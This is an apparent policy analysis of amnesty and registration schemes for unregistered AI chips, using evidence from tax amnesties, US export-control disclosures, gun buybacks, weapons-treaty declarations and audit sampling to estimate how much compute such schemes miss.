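Even if a second amnesty offers the same terms as the first, it can help an owner with a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach their 10^24 FLOP limit in under 12 days. An owner could finish the work, wait for the next amnesty and then register a cluster it no longer needs for anything illegal. The authority would get the registration only after the training run it wanted to prevent. If full forgiveness is certain to return in a year, the expected cost of going ahead with the $60 million project drops from $17 million to about $6.4 million.

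Other tax research also suggests that expectations matter. Alm and Beck (1990), in *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues*, find that an amnesty can reduce compliance if taxpayers expect another one with lax enforcement, and can raise it if they expect tougher enforcement afterwards. They consider the overall effect on tax collections uncertain. According to a post on the tax-policy blog Austaxpolicy, a 2015 study by Bayer, Oberhofer and Winner found that amnesties in other states seemed to make taxpayers expect one at home. People who expect an amnesty evade more, and more evasion puts pressure on the government to offer one, so the expectation can be self-fulfilling. If chip owners reason the same way, an amnesty in one country could delay registration in another that has never offered one.

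A government could try to solve this by keeping the offer open permanently. Andreoni (1991), in *The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty*, argues that a permanent and fully expected amnesty can make a tax system more efficient and fairer. In his account, people confess after a financial shock leaves them unable to bear the risk of an audit, so the amnesty acts partly as insurance. A permanent register with fixed terms would remove the reason to wait for better ones. But it would also remove the deadline, so registrations would arrive gradually and an authority might wait years to see who had registered.

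### When silence is informative

The analysis so far has assumed that staying silent does not affect an owner's chance of detection. That may be wrong if the authority draws conclusions from silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed how such conclusions can force almost everyone to disclose. In their argument, sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it, and buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide.

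Suppose an authority knows that five companies have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 unregistered chips, but not which company has which number. It inspects silent companies more aggressively the more chips it suspects them of having, and at first it assumes an average of 3,000. The companies with 1,000 and 2,000 would rather prove their true numbers than be suspected of having 3,000. Once they do, the average among the silent companies rises to 4,000, so the company with 3,000 has a reason to do the same. The average then rises to 4,500, and the company with 4,000 follows. The authority can then infer that the last silent company has 5,000, even though that company never registered.

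This works only if companies can prove their totals. A company with 1,000 chips can easily show them to an inspector, but it will struggle to show that it has no others. The company with 5,000 can therefore register 1,000 and pass for a small owner. Disclosure also has to be nearly free. If it costs $3.1 million in fees and use limits, a company may not register just to avoid the expense.

Another problem, which Ronald Dye identified in 1985, is that outsiders can't treat a party's silence as bad news if they aren't sure it has anything to disclose. Most companies own no large cluster and have nothing to register. If 10,000 companies could plausibly own one, 50 do, and 30 of those register, the 20 holdouts are hidden among 9,970 silent companies. The chance that any particular silent company has a cluster is then 0.2 percent. The holdouts know that no authority could inspect all 9,970.

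If sales records from chip makers show that the 50 companies each bought more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, the 20 that haven't registered are worth investigating. Some may have sold their chips, but they should be able to name the buyers. The records would make failing to register riskier for the companies listed in them, but not for owners who bought through smugglers or shell companies.

### Deposits and purchases

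A proposed international chip register, OHGOOD (Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database), would automatically reveal missing owners through unclaimed deposits. Chip makers would pay a refundable deposit on every chip they produced, perhaps 5 percent of its cost. The chip's owner would get the money back in instalments, for example one a year for five years. Staff would check a random sample of entries, and owners who had given false information would forfeit part of their deposits. If nobody claimed a deposit, investigators would start with the last known owner.

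For 1,000 H100-equivalents worth $30 million, the deposit would be $1.5 million. A lawful owner who faced no use limits would pay a $0.1 million fee to recover it, but one who faced the 10 percent loss from use limits would not. The company with $10 million of unforgiven liability would not register either, since registering would cost it $13.1 million and hiding would cost $12.5 million, including the lost deposit. A deposit of just over 7 percent would make registering cheaper than hiding for that company.

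The incentive also shrinks with every instalment. On a $30,000 chip, the last payment would be $300, which is unlikely to persuade anyone with a serious reason to hide. The scheme would also not cover chips sold before it began.

Still, unclaimed deposits would give an authority a count of chips whose owners did not respond, which an amnesty can't provide. Some of those chips would be broken, some owners would have forgotten to respond, and a dishonest owner might claim deposits on chips it had passed on to someone else.

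Scher and colleagues propose that governments pay owners of existing chips directly. Governments could buy chips outright and move them to monitored facilities, or owners could keep their chips but house them there in return for subsidised electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them for secret use. These compensation programmes would supplement a legal duty to report.

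A purchase at the market price removes the cost of use limits, because the owner gives up $30 million of chips and receives $30 million in cash. In the example without forgiveness, registering then costs $10.1 million (the $0.1 million fee plus $10 million in liability) and hiding costs $11 million, so the company registers. A subsidy would work more slowly. Running 1,000 H100s at their rated 700 watts uses about 6,100 megawatt-hours a year. At $80 per megawatt-hour, free electricity would be worth about $0.5 million a year and would take more than four years to cover the $2.1 million shortfall in the original example. Neither offer would be enough for the owner of the forbidden project, who values the cluster at twice its market price.

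For finding chips within a country, Scher and colleagues rate these programmes as very useful for clusters of 16 or 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000. They give no rating for larger clusters, which authorities have other ways to find. The inequality suggests why small owners are better candidates for payment. Suppose someone keeps 24 H100s worth $720,000 in a spare room, with a 2 percent chance of discovery and a maximum fine of $1 million. Hiding the chips costs this person about $34,000 on average. Registering them costs $72,000 if use limits reduce their value by 10 percent, even with full forgiveness and no fee. A payment of $38,000, or about $1,600 per chip, would make up the difference, and the alternative is to search a great many homes.

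Between states, the same authors rate compensation as only somewhat useful for clusters of every size from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Governments could share lists of the chips they had bought, but the lists would include only chips that someone had agreed to sell. A state that hides a cluster for military advantage is unlikely to sell it at the market price, and that state may be running the compensation programme itself.

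### Confessing to export violations in the United States

The United States already has a standing offer for companies that break its export rules, including those on AI chips. It comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which imposes civil penalties, and the Justice Department, which prosecutes crimes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) put the maximum civil fine for each violation at $364,992 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The maximum for illegally exporting $30 million of chips in one transaction would be $60 million. The bureau can also bar a company from exporting controlled goods. Companies that disclose their own violations can expect lower penalties, and the bureau generally resolves minor cases within 60 days by issuing a warning letter or taking no action.

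For serious violations, the 2024 rule raised the potential penalties both for companies that disclose and for those that deliberately don't. Earlier guidelines had capped the fine for some disclosed violations at $125,000, even for a $100 million transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the caps because it considered such fines too small to deter anyone. Under the rule, a company that deliberately chooses not to disclose a significant violation can also face a higher penalty. This applies only if the company has discovered the violation, so it gives companies worried about what they might find some reason not to look.

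US law restricts dealings in illegally exported goods, which can leave an owner of smuggled chips unable to use them lawfully. The rule now lets anyone report the violation and ask for permission, even if someone else made the original disclosure. An owner who wants to send the chips back to the United States need only notify the bureau. But the bureau does not promise to grant permission, so the owner of a smuggled cluster would have to report the violation before learning whether it could keep using the chips.

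On the criminal side, the Justice Department adopted a more lenient policy in March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), a company that discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can avoid prosecution, fines and an outside monitor if there are no aggravating circumstances. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, note that the department's National Security Division had previously offered less leniency for export offences because it regarded them as uniquely serious. At the end of March, the division confirmed that the new policy covered export offences (Steptoe, *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*, 2026).

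Bosch, the German engineering group, was the first company to benefit. Between 2020 and 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) values the shipments at $72.4 million. Bosch disclosed them, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. Bosch still had to pay about $36.2 million in total, after the Justice and Commerce Departments each credited part of the other's demand. That was half the value of the shipments and more than three times Bosch's $11.4 million profit on them.

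The maximum legal fine was $144.7 million, twice the value of the shipments. Even if discovery would have brought the maximum, disclosure lowered Bosch's expected fine only if the company put the chance of discovery above 25 percent. Fear of prosecution and of losing access to American technology presumably mattered too. Bosch may also have had reason to think discovery was likely, since other companies had pointed out that the export rules might apply to its products.

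The agreement also shows that a company can confess to a great deal and still be at legal risk. In its letter to Bosch's lawyers, the Department of Justice (2026) stated that it gave no protection to individuals and could reopen the investigation if new information changed its assessment. A similar lack of protection for individuals could seriously hinder the registration of hidden AI chips. The managers who know about a secret cluster are often the ones who arranged it, and they have little reason to recommend a deal that protects only the company.

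US law treats an export violation as criminal only if it is wilful, and Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not. The owner of a deliberately concealed cluster could hardly make the same claim. Because Bosch is an example of a company that misunderstood a complicated rule, it is a poor guide to how a smuggler would respond to the same offer.

Smaller cases are usually cheaper, though not always. The law firm Troutman notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security has said nearly all past disclosures ended in warning letters or no action, yet it fined Exyte, an engineering company, $1.5 million after the company came forward. That uncertainty makes the offer less attractive to a company considering disclosure than its average cost would suggest.

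It is hard to tell how much the American terms have changed behaviour. The bureau introduced its fast track for minor violations in June 2022, and by the following April it had seen no material change in the number of disclosures, according to WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. It then announced that it would treat deliberate non-disclosure as an aggravating factor. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* reports 80 percent more disclosures of serious violations in the 2023 fiscal year than in 2022. The threat of higher penalties may have contributed, but it came halfway through that fiscal year. The United States had also greatly expanded its export controls on Russia and China in 2022, so there were many more rules that companies could violate.

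## What amnesties for guns, hidden wealth and chemical weapons achieved

Export disclosures are a poor guide to uptake because nobody knows how many violations went unreported. Gun amnesties offer somewhat better evidence. Several governments have given owners a limited time to surrender or register guns, and outsiders have tried to estimate how many guns those owners had. Dividing the number of guns surrendered or registered by these estimates gives an uptake rate, although the estimates are usually shaky.

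### New Zealand's paid buyback

In March 2019, attacks on two mosques in Christchurch killed 51 people. Within a month, New Zealand's parliament banned the most destructive rapid-firing guns. Owners had until 20 December to hand theirs in for compensation, have an approved gunsmith modify them to meet the new rules, or apply to keep them for a specific legal purpose. Anyone who did none of these would be holding a prohibited weapon.

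The police held 605 local collection events and also accepted guns through dealers and at police stations. They expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation, or roughly NZ$2,000 per gun if payments for parts and magazines are ignored. Compensation depended partly on a gun's condition. Assessors judged 58 percent of the guns to be new or nearly new and only 2 percent to be in poor condition, so owners were evidently giving up guns that still had value.

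By February 2020, owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). Police estimates of the number of prohibited guns in New Zealand ranged from 54,910 to 240,000.

The range was so wide because New Zealand had licensed gun owners without recording most of their guns. The police started with an estimated 759,000 rifles and 379,000 shotguns, then assumed that the ban covered 5 to 20 percent of the rifles and 1 to 2 percent of the shotguns. They added the 13,175 military-style weapons on record, for a total of 54,910 to 172,525. A second calculation took 5 to 20 percent of 1.2 million guns, or 60,000 to 240,000.

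Economists at the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research reviewed these estimates for the police. They had medium confidence in the total number of guns but low confidence in the share that was prohibited. Import records used different categories from the ban, and owners could easily turn a lawful gun into a prohibited one, for example by fitting a larger magazine. The economists thought even a significant investment in better estimates would leave confidence low.

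The bottom of the range, 54,910 guns, was too low, because the buyback collected 61,332. That count may include 1,195 guns from dealers' stock, which an estimate of guns in the community might leave out, but the total without them is still 60,137. If the top of the range is correct, the uptake rate was only 26 percent and about 179,000 prohibited guns remained. The figures are therefore consistent with anything from modest to almost complete uptake.

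Later data do not settle how many prohibited guns remained after the buyback. NZ Herald's *Firearms seizures in 2025* (2026) reports that police seized 120 prohibited guns in 2025, up from 57 the year before. The 2025 seizures were less than 0.1 percent of the remaining guns if there were 179,000, and 12 percent if there were 1,000. Either rate is plausible, because the owners who ignored the buyback may be farmers whom police have no reason to search. Criminals may also have imported or built some of the seized guns after 2019.

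New Zealand has since started a compulsory register of all lawful guns. According to the New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026), 63 percent of licence holders had joined by June 2026 and registered 683,435 guns. The police expect about 1.1 million by mid-2028. That would roughly match the old estimate of the total stock, but the total was already the more reliable part of the calculation. A register of lawful guns can't show how many prohibited ones are left.

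### The guns that police already knew about

The New Zealand police had much better information about military-style semi-automatics. Owners had needed a special endorsement on their licences, and the police had records of the guns each of them held. The police phoned these owners during the buyback.

Of the 15,037 guns in these records, owners had handed in 10,009 by 20 February 2020. Another 4,211 were going through an official process, such as an application to keep the gun. Together these made up 95 percent, leaving 817 guns for the police to follow up. Some of their owners were lawfully waiting for modifications, and others had made their guns legal by giving up a prohibited part. Some of the records were wrong or out of date.

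Even these records, which were tied to names and licences, were apparently at least 7 percent short. In March 2019, the police had counted 13,175 such guns, but they eventually accounted for 14,220.

Good records let the police measure uptake, which was 95 percent among the owners on record. The records may also have raised uptake, because an owner who gets a call from the police knows that silence is risky. But these owners had also gone through extra licensing and were probably more law-abiding than average. Uptake among other owners might have been just as high. They accounted for roughly 51,000 guns, but nobody knows whether they held 51,000 or 225,000.

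### Australia's unpaid amnesty

From July to September 2017, Australians could hand in unregistered guns without being prosecuted, though the government did not pay for them. Depending on the state, owners could have their guns destroyed, sell them to a dealer, or apply to register and keep them. The amnesty protected only people who were handing guns in, so an owner could still be prosecuted if police found an unregistered gun during an unrelated search. Penalties for unregistered guns include imprisonment, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Permanent National Firearms Amnesty*.

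The National Firearms and Weapons Policy Working Group's *National Firearms Amnesty 2017 Report* (2017) counts 57,324 guns. Owners registered 33,044 of them (58 percent), sold 4,106 and gave up the other 20,174 for destruction. The total overstates how many unregistered guns the amnesty revealed, because it includes an unknown number of already registered guns that their owners no longer wanted.

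Uptake is usually measured against the estimate of 260,000 illicit guns in the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Illicit Firearms in Australia* (2016). By that estimate, uptake was at most 22 percent. The commission called its estimate conservative, so the true rate may have been lower.

There are reasons to doubt the 260,000 figure, however. The commission says it used import figures, seizure trends and other intelligence, but its published explanation is too brief for anyone to repeat the calculation. Its predecessor gave the same figure in 2012, with the same split between 250,000 long guns and 10,000 handguns, according to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The Sporting Shooters' Association of Australia, which opposes tighter gun laws, says a minister admitted that the number began as one department's guess, which another department then adopted.

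The commission later cut its estimate to 200,000. An undated *Media statement* from the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission says the revision drew on imports, seizures and the number of guns surrendered in amnesties. The reduction of 60,000 is close to the number handed in during 2017. If the commission largely subtracted the surrendered guns from its old total, the new figure adds little evidence about how many remain. The new estimate still includes 10,000 handguns, although owners handed in 2,901 in 2017 alone.

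The Australian data are more informative about who came forward. The amnesty mainly targeted the "grey market", guns that owners should have registered or surrendered after a major reform in 1996 but hadn't. Its organisers did not expect many guns from criminals. Police identified only 551 of the guns handed in, about 1 percent, as stolen or missing.

Of the 743 participants who answered a voluntary survey, 72 percent already had a gun licence. Nearly half said their gun was an heirloom or came from a dead person's estate. A third had owned it for less than a year, and 29 percent for at least 20 years. Asked why they came forward, 53 percent mentioned the chance to register the gun, 28 percent a sense of responsibility and only 11 percent a wish to avoid being charged. People willing to fill in a survey may be unusually conscientious, and two-thirds of the respondents were in New South Wales.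 Still, most respondents seem to have wanted to make their gun legal, and many had only recently inherited it.

One gun owner in Victoria bought four military rifles in the 1980s, kept them through the 1996 buyback, and then waited about two decades for another chance to give them up. Australia has since made its amnesty permanent.

Convenience may also have affected how many guns people handed in. Queensland collected about seven times as many guns per resident as Western Australia. Queensland encouraged owners to hand in guns at licensed dealers, whereas Western Australia accepted them only at police stations. But Tasmania collected slightly more per resident than Queensland, and 95 percent of its guns came in through the police. The states also started with different laws and numbers of guns, so the use of dealers can't explain all the variation between them.

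### New York and Connecticut

After a gunman killed 26 people at a Connecticut school in December 2012, New York and Connecticut restricted what they called assault weapons, roughly semi-automatic guns with military-style features. People who already owned such guns could keep them if they registered them.

In New York, registered owners could keep their guns for life but could not sell them or leave them to anyone else in the state. CityLand's *Assault Rifles and The Impact of New York State's SAFE Act* (2018) describes the registration requirement as essentially unenforced, and some county sheriffs openly refused to apply it. Protesters burned registration forms. By June 2015, 23,847 owners had registered 44,485 guns, according to The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015).

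A firearms trade association estimated that New Yorkers owned as many as a million assault weapons, which would make the uptake rate about 4 percent. *The Toughest Gun Control Law In The Nation* (Spitzer, 2020), a review of a book about the law, argues that this estimate is unsupported and far too high. The whole country had about 4 million assault weapons in 2012, and New York has one of the lowest rates of gun ownership.

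New York has about 6 percent of the US population. If its residents had owned these guns at the national rate, they would have had about 240,000, and uptake would have been 19 percent. At half the national rate, uptake would have been 37 percent. But New York's definition was broad and may have included guns that the national estimates left out. Some owners modified their guns so that the law no longer applied, and those guns should not count as missing.

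Connecticut received 47,916 applications to register guns by its deadline at the end of 2013, plus 2,100 incomplete ones that might still be accepted. Haar (2014), in *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*, describes two estimates of how many guns the state should have expected, both from the same trade association. One used national sales and production figures, which implied that Connecticut had 1.2 million rifles in 2011, of which 372,000 used large magazines. The other used 460,000 background checks on people buying rifles from shops and assumed that a quarter of the rifles were AR-15s, the most popular type, which gave 115,000.

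The first figure implies an uptake rate of 13 percent and the second implies 43 percent. The second figure excludes private sales and other types of assault weapon, which would make it too low, but it includes guns that their owners had since sold or taken out of the state, which would make it too high. The trade association opposed registration and may have been happy to show that people were ignoring it, though its lower estimate is at least based on a count of actual transactions.

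Failing to register was a felony in Connecticut, but the state had no plans to search for the guns. In *New Gun Law Poses New Questions About Those Who Break It* (Cohen, 2014), Mike Lawlor, a senior official, said the state knew no more about how many illegal guns there were than about how many residents had illegal drugs. He also thought otherwise law-abiding owners would probably not be convicted of a felony for a first offence.

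Owners registered about 50,000 guns, even though a company using the cost comparison in the previous section would have seen little reason to register. One owner, a dealer named Joel Cramer, had a reason to register even if nobody came looking for his gun. He said he couldn't take an unregistered gun out of his house, so he would have "a $600 toy sitting in the closet doing nothing". He also feared losing his right to own guns at all.

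Connecticut registered about six times as many guns per resident as New York under broadly similar terms. New York may have had fewer eligible guns, partly because it had already banned many of them in 2000, and more of its owners may have refused to register. Without a reliable count of the eligible guns in each state, we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

### The range of uptake rates

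The table puts these results together. It also includes California's first registration period, which ended in 1990.

| Scheme | Came forward | Estimated total | Implied uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, guns already on police records | 14,220 | 15,037 | 95% |
| New Zealand, all prohibited guns | 61,332 | 54,910–240,000 | 26% to nearly all |
| Connecticut | about 50,000 | 115,000–372,000 | 13–43% |
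| Australia, 2017 | up to 57,324 | 260,000 | at most 22% |
| New York | 44,485 | 240,000–1 million | 4–19% |
| California, 1990 | about 7,000 | 300,000 | 2% |

The rates range from 2 to 95 percent, but most of them are very uncertain. New Zealand's overall rate could lie almost anywhere between Australia's and 100 percent. Only the first row has a denominator based on records of individual guns, and those records existed because the police had required a special licence for years. A government planning an amnesty for AI chips therefore has no typical uptake rate to apply to its own scheme.

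California also shows that a register can grow long after its first deadline. By 2015, its register contained 145,253 guns, about 20 times as many as in 1990. The state had widened its definition of an assault weapon, so the increase doesn't show that the original holdouts later registered their guns.

### Hidden bank accounts

Tax authorities have the same difficulty with money hidden abroad. In 2009, the United States offered lower penalties, and a way to avoid prosecution, to people who disclosed concealed foreign accounts. About a month earlier, the Swiss bank UBS had agreed to identify some of its American clients. Account holders therefore learned at almost the same time that they were more likely to be caught and that they would face lower penalties if they confessed, so researchers cannot tell from the timing alone which of the two persuaded them. A leak of bank records can provide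 a better test, because it exposes only some account holders while all of them are offered the same terms.

Some account holders chose a third option, known as quiet disclosure. They began reporting their accounts on the normal forms without entering the programme or admitting that they had hidden anything. A count of the programme's participants would not include them.

Owners of AI chips might try something similar. A company could register an old hidden cluster as if it had just bought it, to avoid questions about the past. The register would be more complete, but the authority would underestimate how much compute had been hidden before the amnesty. The chips' dates of manufacture or first sale would help the authority spot such entries.

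### Weapons that governments declared

For states, the most relevant evidence comes from weapons treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how inspectors have checked compliance with nuclear agreements. Under treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, governments declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors regularly measure what is at the declared sites.

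An early version of this system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections, which shocked governments into strengthening the system considerably. Inspectors can now visit suspicious sites more freely, and they rely on tips from national intelligence agencies to find them. Baker finds no known major failures under the stronger version, though a secret programme that nobody had discovered would not appear in the record.

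Syria is a more direct example of an incomplete declaration. It joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013, while the United States was threatening air strikes. Syria declared somewhat more chemical material than American and Russian officials had estimated, and an international operation removed and destroyed it. Inspectors later found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and the Syrian government amended it repeatedly over the following years. The declaration was therefore incomplete even though it exceeded the outside estimate, which had been too low.

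South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its six nuclear bombs before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed their existence in 1993. It then gave inspectors wide access to its old sites and records, and they found no sign that it had kept anything back. The government had already decided it was better off without the weapons, so it lost little by being open about them.

Syria faced a much greater threat than South Africa but disclosed less completely. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they fit the earlier argument about forbidden projects. A strong threat may produce a declaration, but the declaration is more likely to be complete if the owner no longer wants what it is declaring. A state training a secret military AI model would be in Syria's position, because it would still want the model.

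Nuclear history offers more hope that states would agree to register at all. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. The strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so an incomplete register of AI chips might be worth starting even if its first results are poor.

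### Which terms persuaded owners?

None of these schemes was an experiment, because governments offered the same terms to everyone within a country or state, usually just after a massacre or another event that affected opinion. Any explanation of the differences between them is therefore partly guesswork.

Payment probably helped in New Zealand, where owners had to give up valuable, legally bought guns. But uptake there could have been 26 percent, not much above the maximum for Australia's unpaid amnesty. Australia had also held a paid buyback of handguns, which brought in 68,727 at a budgeted cost of A$69 million, according to the Parliament of Australia's *National Firearms Amnesty 2017*. The unpaid amnesty brought in 2,901. However, the two schemes covered different stocks of guns, and many of the most willing owners had presumably already used the buyback.

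Permission to keep the property seems to have had mixed effects. In the Australian survey, it was the most common reason for participating in the amnesty, but it didn't produce high uptake in New York. This may be because registration improved Australian owners' position by making an illegal gun lawful. New Yorkers had owned their guns lawfully until the rules changed, and registering meant giving their names to the state and never being able to sell the guns locally. If a chip register limits use or resale, its terms will feel more like New York's.

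Detection may have mattered most where owners knew that the authority already had their names. The New Zealand records are the best evidence for this, and the weak enforcement in New York also supports it. Connecticut could have tested the idea cheaply because it had records of background checks for rifle purchases. Haar reports that Lawlor raised the possibility of writing to buyers who hadn't registered. If the state had written first to a random half of them, it would have learned how much a letter increased registration.

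A government offering an amnesty for AI chips could include such a test from the start. It might send half of the known buyers a letter listing the chips they bought and the other half a general announcement. The difference in registration rates between the two groups would measure the effect of the letter, though only among known buyers.

### From guns to chips

AI chips should be easier to count than guns in several ways. A few companies design nearly all the advanced ones, so their sales records could serve the same purpose as New Zealand's list of military-style weapons. Chips also have serial numbers, whereas Connecticut had trouble with ammunition magazines partly because they had none. Nobody can make an advanced AI chip at home, so an estimate of the total number of chips is less likely to miss a large amount of unofficial production. Guns can be made with 3D printers, and in 2025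 New Zealand police seized 87 made this way, compared with two in 2022.

However, sales records become less useful as chips change hands. New Zealand's count of military-style guns varied by 14 percent between March and December 2019, even though each owner had a special licence. Chips pass through server builders, cloud companies and resellers, and smugglers have strong reason to hide where they end up. A large cluster may also be as hard to define as a prohibited gun. Changing a magazine can make a gun illegal, much as adding a third server can bring a small cluster under the draft treaty.

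Price makes a bigger difference. At $30,000 each, buying back 50,000 H100s would cost $1.5 billion. That is more than ten times what New Zealand expected to pay for its entire gun buyback, and converting New Zealand dollars to US dollars would widen the gap. Governments would struggle to pay market prices for every large cluster, so they would probably have to rely on forgiveness or let owners keep their chips.

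Hidden chips are also more useful than hidden guns. Cramer registered because he wanted to take his rifle to a shooting range. A company can train a model on a hidden cluster without moving the chips, and the finished model fits on an ordinary storage drive. The company might eventually need to explain where the model came from, but it can benefit greatly from the chips before then.

The uptake rate is less stable when there are fewer owners. New York's registrants had an average of fewer than two guns each, so no single decision had much effect on the total. Large clusters belong to far fewer owners. If ten companies each have 5,000 unregistered chips, each decision to register moves the uptake rate by 10 percentage points. The same amnesty could have noticeably different results if one company's lawyers gave different advice. This makes past uptake rates even less reliable as predictions,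 and the largest owners worth approaching individually.

Finally, chips age much faster than guns. Australians handed in working weapons from the First World War and a rifle made in 1873. An unregistered gun can remain dangerous for generations, and its owner can wait 20 years for an amnesty. Most AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones appear. An authority that missed many chips in one year may not need to find all of them later if it keeps good records of new sales.

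## Estimating from the registrations alone

Past uptake rates vary too much for an authority to use them to estimate how many AI chips an amnesty has missed, so it may try to estimate the number from the registrations themselves. It could make four calculations, ranging from a count of verified chips to an experiment with the terms of the offer. Calculations that reveal more about the missing chips require more assumptions.

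Most of the examples here use an amnesty in which owners register 600 clusters with a total of 50,000 H100-equivalents.

### Counting only what inspectors can confirm

The 50,000 is a lower bound on what was unregistered before the amnesty only if the authority first removes the entries that shouldn't count. Random checks are a poor way to catch duplicates, because if an owner and a renter both register the same cluster, an inspector who checks either entry will find the chips at the registered location. The authority therefore has to compare serial numbers across the whole register.

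Serial numbers also help to identify chips that people bought to collect a payment. Chip makers' records should show when each chip left the factory, so the authority can exclude any that left after the government announced the amnesty. Used chips are harder to classify. The floor should include chips bought from another unregistered owner, since they were unregistered all along, but not chips imported for the payment.

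A flat payment per chip would also encourage owners to register broken chips, since they would have little to lose. Requiring a minimum amount of working compute should exclude these chips.

The authority can inspect a random sample of the remaining entries to estimate how many are false. Suppose inspectors check 150 entries and all are genuine. If 2 percent of the entries were false, the chance of this result would be 0.98^150, or 4.8 percent, and it would be lower still if more were false. The authority can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 2 percent of entries are false. Drug-safety researchers use a shortcut for this calculation, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the rule of 3. If an event never occurs among n cases, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

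Two percent of entries can represent much more than 2 percent of chips. Here, 2 percent would be 12 entries. If those were the 12 largest, with 2,000 H100-equivalents each, they would account for 24,000 of the 50,000.

Accountants have the same problem with invoices of different sizes, and they solve it by sampling dollars instead of invoices. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes the method. For a chip register, the auditors would line up all 50,000 declared H100-equivalents, pick 150 of them, and inspect the entries to which they belong. An entry of 200 is then ten times as likely to get a visit as an entry of 20. If the auditors find no errors, the formula in Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, gives an upper limit on the false amount of

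declared total × (1 − α^(1/n)),

where n is the number of units in the sample and α is the accepted risk of error. With α = 0.05 and n = 150, the limit is about 990 H100-equivalents, so the floor is about 49,000.

If the inspectors pick every 333rd unit, they are sure to visit any entry larger than 333 units. Auditors usually examine such entries separately. With 12 entries of 2,000 H100-equivalents each, the inspectors could use 12 of their 150 visits on those and sample the other 26,000 with the remaining 138. A clean result would then limit the false amount to about 560.

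Certainty would require far more inspections. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that an auditor who can't accept any risk should start with the largest entry and work down until the unchecked remainder is small enough. If the 588 smaller clusters were all the same size, inspectors would have to visit 578 of the 600 to bring that remainder below 1,000. The paper instead proposes a method that lets auditors stop a random audit as soon as the result is precise enough. The method can also use predictions of which entries are wrong, and it stops relying on them if they turn out to be useless. Electricity bills could supply such predictions for clusters.

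Audits that find no errors may be rare. The National Academies report cites a study of company accounts in which the median error rate was 2.4 percent of items for money owed by customers and 15.4 percent for inventories. The researchers had chosen accounts with many errors, so typical rates are probably lower. But even at 2.4 percent, an audit of 150 items would have less than a 3 percent chance of finding no errors.

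When auditors do find errors, they often use a formula called the Stringer bound, which raises the limit according to how wrong each entry is. One completely false entry among the 150 would raise the limit from 990 to about 1,600 H100-equivalents, while one that claimed twice as many chips as the owner had would raise it to about 1,300. Berger and colleagues criticise the Stringer bound for usually overstating the total error, but when setting a floor, overstating the error is safer than understating it.

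A clean audit is also reliable only if inspectors can recognise a false entry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the March 2026 indictment of three men for diverting AI servers to China. They allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas to fool the manufacturer's auditors. A broker and one of the men allegedly later prepared some of these replicas for a government inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. No court has ruled on these allegations.

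The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US auditing standard, separates the risk of drawing an unlucky sample from risks unrelated to sampling. The 95 percent figure covers only the first. If replica chips fooled inspectors half the time, the limit on false compute would double to about 4 percent. Making the chips run a timed calculation during the visit would be a better test than reading their labels.

Sampling by declared size is bad at catching owners who under-declare. An entry of 20 H100-equivalents has about a 6 percent chance of a visit, even if its owner has 5,000. The floor still holds, because it only has to avoid overcounting. But the audit can show only that owners have what they declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for omissions as a separate task.

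### Assuming a maximum uptake rate

However good the audit, the floor on the chips that are still unregistered stays at zero. The quickest way to raise it is to assume a maximum uptake rate, q. As before, let B be the compute that was unregistered before the amnesty and A what is still unregistered afterwards. If R is the amount registered, B is at least R/q, so

A ≥ R/q − R = R(1 − q)/q.

With R = 50,000, the result depends enormously on q.

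| Assumed maximum uptake | Minimum still unregistered (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2,600 |
| 90% | 5,600 |
| 50% | 50,000 |
| 20% | 200,000 |
| 2% | 2,450,000 |

The authority can't determine from the registrations alone which row applies. Breaking the total down by region or cluster size doesn't help, because each subtotal has its own unknown uptake rate.

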